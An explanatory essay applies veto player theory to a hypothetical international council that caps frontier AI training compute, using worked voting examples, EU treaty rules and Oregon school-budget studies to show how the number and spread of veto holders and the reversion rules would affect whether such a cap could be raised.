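# Veto player theory and the stability of a pause on frontier AI scale-up

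## The decision to scale up and the idea of a veto player

The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced veto player theory in 1995 to explain why some political systems change their laws easily and others hardly at all. His explanation depends mainly on how many people or bodies can block a change and how far apart their preferences are. He built the theory to compare parliaments, presidents and coalition governments, but it applies to any body with an existing rule and a set procedure for replacing it.

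Suppose that a group of governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train each new frontier AI model, and that raising the limit required the approval of an international council. How long the limit lasted would depend on which council members could block an increase and what they wanted. No such council exists as of December 2026, so any claim about how one would behave is a prediction from the theory or an inference from other institutions.

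### Training compute and the second decision

Developers train a large AI model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). Ten thousand chips that each carry out 400 trillion useful operations a second need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Scale-up means raising the amount of training compute that the rules permit.

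Negotiators would have two reasons to choose training compute as the quantity to limit. First, more compute has reliably produced more capable models, a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence for this scaling law covers more than a decade. Second, an inspector who knows the chips, their speed and the planned running time can calculate the total before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. Compute tracks capability only loosely, since better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so a cap on compute would probably slow capability growth without stopping it.

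A temporary cap requires two decisions, because governments have to set it and somebody later has to raise it. Public appeals have mostly focused on the first decision. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter whose text the AI Safety Newsletter reproduced. Over 50,000 people called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The letter sets conditions for lifting the ban but does not specify who would judge whether they had been met. One government's advisers might see a consensus where another's saw a vocal faction, so whether the ban was lifted would depend on whose judgment counted.

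States that can agree to set a cap may not be able to agree to raise it. They may sign because each prefers a common limit to an unlimited race. Years later, they must choose between the old limit and a particular higher one, and a member that was glad to sign may prefer the old limit to every higher limit proposed.

### The politics in 2026

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. A credible pause, they wrote, has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It would also need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had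 stopped, although training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. None of these arrangements existed in June, when The Next Web reported the proposal in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

In late July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version carried 1,171 signatures, and a week later the US congressman Josh Gottheimer put the count above 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want one, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,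 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The heads of the laboratories went further in September, though again short of a halt. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability and for coordination first among democracies and then with authoritarian governments, but said that pacing does not mean halting training. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without some assurance that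 the others will not exploit it. People who want slower progress evidently disagree widely about how much slower it should be. By November Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while proposing legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), replied on 2 December that even the standards Anthropic holds up as best practice are woefully inadequate.

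Governments have made less progress with one another. When the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards on AI and President Trump resisted curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). But they agreed to open a channel on AI safety (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News). Five days later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

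Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later neither side had explained how that would work, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A safety channel, unspecified guardrails and a principle about military decisions do not amount to a limit on training compute, still less to a rule about who may raise one.

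### Veto holders, ideal points and the status quo

Political scientists used to classify countries as presidential or parliamentary, two-party or multiparty, and unicameral or bicameral. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) instead compared them by one property, their capacity to produce policy change. A veto player, or veto holder, is a person or body that must agree before the status quo, meaning the existing policy, can change. In Greece, the veto player is the parliament. In the United States, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, though two-thirds of both chambers can override a presidential veto. Both examples come from *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), which extends the theory to qualified majorities, referendums and control of the agenda. Tsebelis's 2002 book *Veto Players* is the fullest statement of the theory.

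Constitutions create some veto holders and party politics creates others. A party in a coalition government usually has no legal veto, but its partners cannot legislate without it. In the 1995 article, Tsebelis quotes a Danish liberal leader describing such a coalition: "We could stop everything we did not like." On an AI council, the member states would be the obvious veto holders. A national legislature that had to ratify each new cap would be another.

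To predict what veto holders will accept, Tsebelis gives each an ideal point, the outcome it most prefers. He assumes that each prefers outcomes nearer to its ideal point and is indifferent between outcomes equally far from it. The analyst also has to locate the status quo, which can be difficult. For example, a new law on workers' health and safety may cover sick pay, pregnancy leave and mental-health care, which were previously under separate statutes. Nobody can then say where the old policy stood until the new bill is written. A compute cap is easier to locate because it is one published number.

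Tsebelis uses the term "policy stability" for the difficulty of significantly changing the status quo. He gauges it by the winset, the set of proposals that could be adopted over the status quo. Policy is more stable when the winset is smaller, and no change is possible when it is empty.

The theory applies to councils of states as well as parliaments. For years an informal understanding, the Luxembourg compromise, made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, so each government held a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced voting by qualified majority. Tsebelis writes that hundreds of measures followed and that the single market was complete within five years. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the governments gave up their vetoes largely in order to build that market, so the new voting rule coincided with a wish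 for change.

Tsebelis takes no position on whether stability is good. An observer who likes the status quo will want it to be hard to change, and one who dislikes it will want the opposite. He calls this a tautology and says he has often been surprised that people ignore it. Political scientists tend to value a system that can respond to new conditions, while economists tend to value one that can commit to its rules, so that private actors can rely on them.

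A compute cap would divide people in the same way. Someone who believes that 10^25 FLOP is about as far as anyone can safely go would see a deadlocked council as a safeguard, while someone waiting on a medicine that a larger model might find would see the deadlock as a harm. If lowering the cap required the same parties' consent as raising it, deadlock would also make it hard to lower a cap that had been set too high.

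### A stable pause and a stable agreement

A pause can be stable, in that its cap stays where it is, while the agreement behind it is unstable, in that members leave. Tsebelis gives a reason to expect that a cap that can't be changed could drive members out. He expects coalition governments with many veto holders and wide differences among them to be short-lived, because they cannot adapt when circumstances change suddenly. In presidential systems, he expects the regime itself to become unstable. His 1995 article reports that the available evidence supported both predictions.

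This reasoning about cabinets applies to a treaty only by analogy. If a country outside the agreement trained a much larger model, one member might find the cap intolerable and consider leaving while another still blocked any increase. The treaty could then collapse without its cap ever having changed. In one respect a council would be worse off than a cabinet, because a country's laws still bind everyone in it after a coalition government falls, whereas a state that leaves a treaty is normally free of the cap. Conversely, a council that raised its cap every year might keep all its members but pause very little.

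### A council of three

In a simple example, a council has three members, A, B and C, and all three must consent to any change in the cap on compute for a single training run. The cap is written as an exponent of ten and currently stands at 25, meaning 10^25 FLOP. A's ideal point is 25.2, B's is 26 and C's is 27. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of any government's position, and starting at 25 keeps the arithmetic easy.

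On this scale, raising the cap by 1 multiplies the permitted compute by ten, raising it by 0.4 multiplies it by about 2.5 (10^0.4 ≈ 2.51), and raising it by 0.2 multiplies it by about 1.6. Under the nearest-point assumption, each member finds the present cap of 25 exactly as good as the higher cap that is the same distance above the member's ideal point as 25 is below it.

| Member | Ideal point | Ideal compute, as a multiple of the present cap | Higher cap it finds as good as 25 |
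|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.2 | about 1.6 | 25.4 (about 2.5 times the compute) |
| B | 26 | 10 | 27 (100 times) |
| C | 27 | 100 | 29 (10,000 times) |

A would vote for any cap between 25 and 25.4 and against anything higher, even though it thinks the present cap too low.

The last column rests on two assumptions. One is that members judge distance by ratios, so going from one unit of compute to ten is as big a step as going from ten to a hundred. This fits scaling laws, which link capability to proportional increases in compute. If members instead judged distance by the absolute difference in the number of operations, C's point of indifference would fall from 10,000 times the present cap to 199 times, while A's would fall only from 2.5 times to about 2.2.

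The other assumption is symmetry, meaning that overshooting the ideal is as bad as falling short of it. Tsebelis concedes in a note to the 1995 article that real legislators care which side of their ideal a budget falls on, but argues that allowing for this would complicate the presentation without changing the logic. A cautious government might well regard too much compute as worse than too little, and allowing for that would change the numbers. If A minded each step above its ideal twice as much as a step below, its limit would drop from 25.4 to 25.3, which is only double the present cap.

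All three members want a higher cap than the one in force, but they disagree about how much higher. C's ideal cap is about 63 times A's.

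## How the number and spread of veto holders limit change

Under unanimity, the member that wants the smallest increase sets the limit. In the council of three, that member is A, which refuses any cap above 25.4 even though B and C would accept far more.

### The largest increase under unanimity

If the present cap is s and a member's ideal point is x, with x above s, the member accepts a higher cap p as long as p is no further from x than s is, so p − x ≤ x − s, or p ≤ 2x − s. This assumes that an indifferent member votes yes, which simplifies the arithmetic. The largest rise the member accepts is therefore 2(x − s), twice the gap between the present cap and its ideal. For A, with an ideal of 25.2 and a present cap of 25, that is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, calls the point 2x − s the reflection of s through the member's ideal point.

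The winset under unanimity is the overlap of all the members' acceptable ranges. Every range starts at 25, so the overlap is the shortest range, A's, which runs from 25 to 25.4. The council can therefore raise permitted compute to at most about 2.5 times its present level, although two of its three members want at least ten times.

Suppose the cap rises all the way to 25.4. A then wants it slightly lower, B and C want it higher, and each side can block the other. The same deadlock holds at every cap from 25.2 to 27, the lowest and highest ideal points. This range is the core, the set of rules that the members cannot agree to replace. Below 25.2 all three want a higher cap, and above 27 all three want a lower one. The cap therefore stays at 25.4 until some government changes its mind, and it can rise further only if A's ideal moves above 25.4.

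A council can also fail to make a change that all its members would accept. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, describes a legislature that passes its favourite bill without anticipating the executive's veto. The old law sometimes survives even though both sides would have preferred a compromise. If B and C insisted on 26, A would refuse and the cap would stay at 25, which all three like less than 25.2. The effort of negotiating can have a similar effect. A gains at most 0.2 from any change, and if reopening the treaty were more trouble than that gain was worth, A would leave the cap alone. *Decision Making in Political Systems* gives this as one reason for treating a small winset as a sign of stability even when it is not empty.

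In practice, A might not know its own ideal point, since the right cap depends on how dangerous larger models turn out to be. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) deals with a veto holder in this position. If the harm it expects from a wrong policy grows with the square of the error, its vote depends only on its average estimate of the right cap, and it accepts an increase of up to twice the amount by which that average exceeds the current cap. If A thought 25 and 25.4 were equally likely to be the right cap, it would vote as if it were sure of 25.2. A reassuring safety result that raised A's estimate by 0.1 would raise the highest cap it accepts by 0.2, to 25.6, while an accident that lowered the estimate by 0.2 would lead it to reject any increase.

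### Adding members

If a fourth state, D, joins with a veto and an ideal point of 26.5, then with the cap at 25 it would accept any increase up to 28. The council's limit is still 25.4 and its core still runs from 25.2 to 27, so D's veto changes nothing. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A new veto holder whose ideal point lies among those of the existing ones does not change what they can agree on. Ten more members with ideal points between 25.2 and 27 would have no effect either.

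A fifth state, E, joins with an ideal point of 24.5, about a third of the compute now permitted. E opposes any increase, and the other four oppose any reduction. The core now runs from 24.5 to 27 and contains the present cap, so the winset is empty. E's accession therefore prevents the council from changing the cap, whereas D's had made no difference.

Only the lowest ideal point in the core limits an increase, and only the highest limits a decrease. A newcomer at 28 would therefore not make it harder to raise the cap from 25, but would make a high cap harder to lower. For example, A, B and C would all vote to reduce a cap of 27.5, but with the newcomer that cap would lie inside the core and the reduction would fail. Someone who expects to want a lower cap later therefore has as much reason to worry about enthusiastic members as someone waiting for an increase has to worry about cautious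 ones.

The spread of veto holders therefore matters more than their number. Yataganas and Tsebelis (2005), in *The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe*, illustrate this with a drawing of five veto holders inside a triangle formed by three others. Policy is more stable under the three because they are further apart. On the compute scale, a council of two with ideal points at 24.5 and 27 cannot move from 25 in either direction, while a council of five at 25.2, 25.6, 26, 26.5 and 27 can move to 25.4.

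### Why headcount still matters

Adding a veto holder can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it, because any change then needs one more party's consent. Each accession therefore risks making change harder, and the risk adds up when nobody knows in advance what the members will want.

Suppose each member's ideal point is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length 1, independently of the others. The n ideal points divide the range into n + 1 gaps, and by symmetry every gap has the same average length, 1/(n + 1). Under unanimity, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, so it includes every gap except the two at the ends, and its expected length is (n − 1)/(n + 1). On average, the core covers half the range with three members, two-thirds with five and seven-eighths with fifteen.

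Most of the loss comes from the first few members. A fourth member has an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three, while a sixteenth has only a one-in-eight chance of falling outside the range of the first fifteen. Real governments also do not form their views independently. If fifteen states belonged to three blocs that each agreed internally, the council would behave like a council of three, and the expected core would be half the range.

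The number of members that decide independently thus matters more than the number of seats. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) finds something similar in a model of a polarised parliament where independent legislators sit alongside party blocs. Under a two-thirds rule, no party can pass a law alone, so laws need broad agreement. Once the independents exceed a certain number, a two-thirds majority becomes very unlikely and the share of proposals that pass falls sharply. A council of states without party discipline might face this problem from the start, though the model covers legislators and does not include a treaty.

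### Qualified majorities

Drafters who worry about a member like E can require fewer votes for a change. Suppose a change needs k of n votes, where k is more than half, and the members' ideal points are ranked from lowest to highest. If the cap is at or above the (n − k + 1)th ideal point, at most k − 1 members want it higher, so they cannot raise it. Similarly, members cannot lower a cap that is at or below the kth ideal point. The core therefore runs from the (n − k + 1)th ideal point to the kth.

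Miller calls the members at these two positions the pivots. When the cap is below the core, the lower pivot limits increases as A did under unanimity, so the cap can rise by at most twice the gap between it and that pivot's ideal point. In the council of five, the ideal points are 24.5 (E), 25.2 (A), 26 (B), 26.5 (D) and 27 (C). Each time the requirement falls by one vote, the member with the next-higher ideal point becomes the lower pivot.

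| Votes needed | Lower pivot | Highest cap reachable from 25 | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | E | 25 (no increase) | 24.5 to 27 |
| 4 of 5 | A | 25.4 | 25.2 to 26.5 |
| 3 of 5 | B | 27 | 26 only |

The original council of three gives the same result under majority rule. Two votes are enough, B is the pivot, and the cap can reach 27, or a hundred times the present compute. It would probably not stay there, since A and B both prefer anything between 25 and 27 to 27. The only cap that no majority would replace is 26, B's ideal. This is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. The cap the council would choose from the winset depends on who makes the proposals.

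Miller considers a small core, ideally a single point, best because a large one leaves a body unable to respond when its members' preferences change. That is debatable for a compute cap, because under majority rule in the council of three, the stable cap would follow B's government anywhere between A's ideal point and C's. A single election in B could move the cap from 26 to as high as 27 or as low as 25.2, which is ten times the compute or about a sixth of it.

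Under a rule that requires k of n votes, the core runs from the (n − k + 1)th ideal point to the kth. It spans 2k − n − 1 gaps, so its expected length is (2k − n − 1)/(n + 1). For a council of fifteen, the expected length is 14/16, or 0.875, if all fifteen votes are needed, 4/16, or 0.25, if ten are enough, and zero if eight are enough. Moving from unanimity to a two-thirds rule therefore reduces the expected range in which the council would be stuck by about 71%.

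A two-thirds rule also limits how much the expected core grows as more states join the council. Under this rule the core levels off at one third of the range, and with 150 members and 100 votes required it is 0.32, whereas under unanimity it approaches the whole range. Unanimity therefore does more harm to a treaty meant for wide membership than to one among a handful of states.

Tsebelis points out that when the rules require a majority of all members, and not just of those voting, every absence raises the share of those present who must agree. If a third of the European Parliament is absent, a measure that needs an absolute majority must win three-quarters of those present. In the council of fifteen, three absences would mean that ten of the remaining twelve had to agree, and the expected core would grow from 0.25 to 0.54. Three members who attended but voted against every change would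 have the same effect. He gives the example of French governments in the Fourth Republic, which often announced that they would not count Communist votes in their favour and so had to find a larger majority among everyone else.

### A second issue

A council that capped training compute would also have to decide how to check compliance. A different council, with two members, X and Y, might set both the cap and the intrusiveness of inspections. The first coordinate is the cap in steps of 0.5 above 25, so 0 means 25 and 4 means 27. The second is intrusiveness, from 0, where developers only file reports, to 3, where inspectors work permanently inside the data centres. A step counts equally on both scales, which simplifies the geometry but is unlikely to be true of any real government.

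X's ideal point is (0, 0), a cap of 25 with light inspections, and Y's is (4, 0), a cap of 27 with light inspections. The rule in force is (2, 1.5), a cap of 26 with fairly intrusive inspections. Its distance from each ideal point is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. Each member accepts any package inside a circle of radius 2.5 around its ideal point, and the two circles overlap in a lens-shaped area below the rule in force. One package in this area is (2, 0), which keeps the cap at 26 but makes inspections light, and it is 2 away from each ideal point.

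If inspections were fixed, the cap would stay at 26, because X wants a lower cap and Y wants a higher one. If inspections are also negotiable, X will accept a cap of up to 26.25, which allows about 1.8 times the compute, in return for light inspections. Adding a second issue can therefore allow an increase that negotiating over the cap alone would not.

Adding a third veto holder, Z, with an ideal point at (2, 3) makes any change impossible. Z is content with a cap of 26 and wants permanent inspectors. The rule in force is 1.5 from Z's ideal point, so Z accepts only packages inside a circle of that radius around it. The lowest point of the circle is (2, 1.5), which is also the highest point of the lens on which X and Y agree. The two areas touch only at that point, which is the rule in force.

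Z's position on the cap is exactly halfway between X's and Y's, so if the cap were the only issue, Z's veto would block no change that X or Y wouldn't already block. Z's veto matters because of its position on inspections. Someone designing a council would therefore get a false sense of safety if they checked only candidate members' positions on compute.

With two issues, the core under unanimity is the polygon whose corners are the outermost ideal points, here the triangle XYZ, and a new member inside it has no effect. Tsebelis proves this for any number of issues. The idea is that if all the existing veto holders prefer a proposal to the rule in force, their ideal points lie on the proposal's side of the line of points equally far from both, and so does the whole polygon. A newcomer inside the polygon is therefore also closer to the proposal and votes for it.

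The triangle also shows which changes of government would matter. If an election moved Z from (2, 3) to (3, 3), the rule in force would still lie inside the triangle and could not change, even though Z now wanted a higher cap. If Z moved to (2, 1) instead, the rule would fall outside, and the three could cut inspections to as little as 0.5. *Decision Making in Political Systems* illustrates the same pattern with a drawing in which one of three veto holders shifts its position without affecting policy, while a replacement with different views makes change possible.

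Majority rule is much less stable with two issues than with one, because for any package, some majority prefers another. Suppose X, Y and Z decide by two votes out of three. Starting from (2, 0), X and Z both prefer (1, 1.5), a cap of 25.5 with moderate inspections. Y and Z both prefer (3, 2) to that, which raises the cap by a factor of ten, to 26.5, with stricter inspections. But X and Y prefer (2, 0) to (3, 2), so the council returns to where it began.

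With more than one issue, majority rule usually has no core. One exists only if the members' ideal points happen to balance in opposite pairs around one member. In all other cases, as the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s, some chain of majority votes leads from any package to any other. Miller thinks talk of chaos is exaggerated, because getting far from the centre usually takes many steps and proposals that jump wildly back and forth. Still, a pause that depended on simple majorities would be open to challenge at every meeting.

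A higher threshold stops the cycling. Yataganas and Tsebelis cite a theorem by Joseph Greenberg that guarantees a core if the required share of votes exceeds m/(m + 1), where m is the number of issues. For this guarantee with two issues, a council of fifteen must require eleven votes, because ten is exactly two-thirds. With three issues, it must require twelve. A slightly lower threshold may be enough in practice. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which no 64% majority would replace the average voter's preferred outcome, however many issues there are.

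Below Greenberg's threshold, a core may still exist, depending on what the members want. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari 1997) works out when a core can exist and survive small shifts in members' views. If the core is at some member's ideal point, there can be at most 2k − n issues, where k is again the number of votes needed out of n. With fifteen members, the limit is five issues if ten votes are needed and one if eight are. 2k − n is also how many of a decision's supporters the losing side must win over to reverse it. Saari gives the example of the papacy, where elections by simple majority had several times led to rival popes. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council adopted a two-thirds rule, so opponents who wanted to replace a pope then had to win over half of the cardinals who had voted for him.

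### Members that are themselves divided

The examples so far treat each member as a single decision-maker with one ideal point, but a real member might need its legislature's approval before it could consent. This changes little when there is only one issue, because a legislature that decides by simple majority behaves exactly like its median legislator. B could therefore be a parliament of 500 whose median legislator wants a cap of 26.

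With two or more issues there is usually no median legislator, so political scientists use a substitute called the yolk. A median line is one with no more than half of the legislators' ideal points on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre stands in for the legislature's position, and its radius r measures how far the legislature is from having a true median. If the rule in force lies at distance d from the centre, any replacement that a majority would accept lies within d + 2r of the centre. A single decision-maker at the centre would accept only replacements within d.

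If X, Y and Z were three equal factions in one state's parliament instead of three states, their yolk would be the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, with its centre at about (2, 1.07) and a radius of about 1.07. The rule in force, (2, 1.5), is 0.43 from the centre. A single leader at the centre would accept only packages within 0.43 of it, while some majority in the parliament might accept packages as far as 2.57 from it. Three factions are an extreme case, since the yolk tends to shrink as the number of voters grows.

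*Decision Making in Political Systems* concludes that, under simple majority rule, policy is generally less stable when veto holders are more internally divided. A divided body gives a proposer more possible majorities. Applying this to real legislatures is harder because the yolk is laborious to compute. A common shortcut uses only the median lines that pass through at least two ideal points. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (2024) shows that, with two issues and an odd number of voters, this shortcut can give a radius only about half the true one. With three or more issues, the error can be arbitrarily large. An analyst who relied on the shortcut could badly underestimate how far a legislature might move.

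The effect of division reverses when the body needs a qualified majority. The United States, for example, ratifies treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Tsebelis uses the term q-cohesion for how close a body's centre is to the voter who decides whether the qualified majority is reached. The closer they are, the larger the winset.

A country's average position is a poor guide to its vote on a cap when ratification needs two-thirds. Suppose B has a nine-member legislature whose ideal points are 0.2 apart, running from 25.2 to 26.8 with a median of 26. Under simple majority, B's limit is 27. If B needs six of the nine votes to consent, the fourth legislator from the bottom decides. That legislator's ideal point is 25.8, so the limit falls to 26.6. If the ideal points are 0.4 apart around the same median, the deciding legislator is at 25.6 and the limit is 26.2.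 If they are one unit apart, the deciding legislator is at 25 and B blocks every increase, even though its median legislator still wants ten times the present compute.

### Majorities in two groups of states

Negotiators may also require separate majorities in two groups, perhaps the states that host the large AI developers and the states that do not. Each group then acts as one collective veto holder. If each group has an odd number of members and votes by simple majority on a single issue, the core runs between the two groups' median positions, and the more cautious median limits any increase.

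If a sixth state, F, joins with an ideal point of 24.9, and all six vote together with four votes enough to pass a proposal, the lower pivot is A at 25.2 and the cap can rise to 25.4. Suppose instead that B, C and D form one group, A, E and F form another, and a proposal needs two votes out of three in each. It still needs four votes in total, but the median of the second, more cautious group is F, which wants a cap below 25, so no increase can pass. If the groups are A, C and E, and B, D and F, the medians are 25.2 and 26, and the cap can again reach 25.4. How the drafters sort states into groups can therefore matter as much as the number of votes they require. The cap is most stable when the groups follow the main line of disagreement, and members of such groups would also be the most likely to demand a separate vote.

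A higher voting threshold in one group makes change harder and moves the outcome towards that group. Yataganas and Tsebelis explain this with the European Union, where the Council and the Parliament must both agree to most laws. When the Council goes from majority voting to unanimity, it must satisfy a member it could previously outvote, and any compromise with the Parliament shifts towards what that member will accept.

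An extra requirement may also add almost nothing. The Treaty of Nice, which EU governments agreed in 2000, required a Council decision to have a qualified majority of weighted votes, a majority of states, and states with 62% of the population. Yataganas and Tsebelis counted the combinations of the 25 member states that could pass a measure. The weighted votes alone left 1,204,448 winning combinations, about 3.6% of the total, and the other two requirements together removed only 712 of them. A 2003 proposal to drop the weighted votes and keep the other two tests, with the population share at 60%, would have raised the share of winning combinations to 22.5%. Yataganas and Tsebelis acknowledge that their count treats every combination as equally likely and ignores what the governments want. Like-minded governments could pass laws easily even if very few combinations could win.

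## What applies when no decision is reached

So far, the council of three has kept its cap of 25 whenever it failed to agree. A treaty could instead let the cap expire on a fixed date, or make it fall or rise by a set amount unless the members voted otherwise. Political scientists use the term "reversion point" for the rule that applies when members fail to agree. Members compare each proposal with the reversion point, even if that point differs from the cap in force.

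Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, criticized theorists who admired unanimity for mostly neglecting this rule. They assumed that a failure to agree leaves everyone free to act alone, so nobody consents to anything worse than independence. That is true when governments negotiate a founding treaty. Once they have a common policy and cannot leave, a failure to agree keeps the policy in force, and a single member that likes it can preserve it long after circumstances have changed.

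His example is the European Community's farm policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above world levels. Its cost rose from just over 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany and the United Kingdom, the large net contributors, could not cut the guarantees without the consent of countries that gained from them. The guarantees would continue by default, but by 1984 the Community was running out of money to pay for them, and raising its revenue also required unanimity. That year the members accepted a fairly permissive quota on milk production.

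### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model a vote in which only one party, the agenda setter, can make proposals. The setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the others vote it down, a reversion point that the setter does not control takes effect. The setter therefore proposes the outcome it likes best among those that enough voters would prefer to the reversion point.

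Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that a majority of voters will approve. Suppose the median voter's ideal is $900 per pupil, and that voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. If a failed vote would leave the schools with $600 (the reversion), the median voter accepts anything up to $1,200, so the superintendent asks for $1,200. If the reversion is $300, the superintendent can ask for $1,500. If it is $900 or more, no increase can pass. A taxpayers' group that had the reversion cut from $600 to $300 to save money would raise the budget by $300. They point out that most voters may be better off when officials can levy some tax without voter approval, because the threat of having no schools then disappears.

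They give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one to do so. The worse the old bridge, the more the voters will pay for a new one. If it is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one. If voters' preferences are not assumed to be symmetrical, the voter whose consent the department needs is not always the median voter, and may change as the old bridge deteriorates.

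The setter's power depends on nobody else being able to put an alternative to a vote, a condition Romer and Rosenthal call barriers to entry. Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to national governments. In the United States, Congress normally presents the president with a finished bill to sign or veto, so it has more influence over legislation than the term "presidential system" suggests. On an AI council, the right to propose might belong to a chair, a technical secretariat or every member. If any member could promptly propose a rival cap, an offer would hardly be take-it-or-leave-it.

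### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where each school district could raise a certain sum without a vote but needed voters' approval every year to spend more. The sum depended on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year. The reversion point therefore varied widely between districts for reasons no current superintendent could influence. If districts simply set the budgets their median voters wanted, these differences should not have affected spending.

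Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts that voted in 1971, where the first proposals averaged $957 per pupil. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts with a reversion just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after controlling for income, the tax cost of extra spending and the number of children per family, though the standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%. Voters had reason to take the threat of closure seriously, because failed votes had closed schools in some districts for several months.

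Above the $211 threshold, the results contradict the simple model. A 10% higher reversion went with a proposal about 1.8% higher, whereas the model predicts a lower one. On these estimates, a district with a reversion of about $430 would have proposed as much as one that faced closure. Ladha and colleagues note that the prediction becomes ambiguous when the superintendent does not know who will vote. Districts that spent heavily in 1916 may also still have cared more about schools in 1971. Oregon is therefore better evidence that a reversion voters dread strengthens the setter than that every small worsening of the reversion does.

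Voters also misjudged the reversion. Districts received state aid averaging $229 per pupil whether or not voters approved the budget, but they voted as if the aid did not exist. With the aid included, nearly every district was above the threshold. Some voters may therefore have approved larger budgets to prevent closures that were not going to happen.

In 1987 Oregon introduced a "safety net" that let a district that lost its vote spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the budget that would apply if they voted no. In August and September 1987, 37 districts used the safety net, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987). That count does not show that voters had become more willing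 to reject budgets, since 42 of the 111 districts in 1971 had also lost their first vote.

Other studies suggest that setters matter but do not always get what they want. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) studied Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that spending depended on the decisions of school boards and administrators as well as on the median voter's characteristics. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps voters in a small district can more easily confront the superintendent and demand a different offer. A council of a few states might resemble the small districts in this respect.

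### Four reversion points for one council

Suppose the council of three still needs unanimity and the ideal points are still 25.2 for A, 26 for B and 27 for C. Only the reversion point changes.

If the cap stays at 25 when the council fails to agree, the limit is 25.4, as before. A would propose 25.2, and B and C would each propose 25.4.

Suppose instead that the cap lapses if the council reaches no decision, and that developers would then train models at 28, a thousand times the present limit. C's ideal is now 1 away from the reversion point, so C accepts any cap from 26 to 28. A and B accept all of these caps too, so the council can agree on any of them. Even if only A can propose caps, the best it can get is 26, ten times the present limit. It cannot renew the cap of 25, because C prefers 28 with no cap. A would do better if developers would go further without a cap. If they would reach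 28.8, C would accept a cap as low as 25.2 to prevent it, and A could get its ideal.

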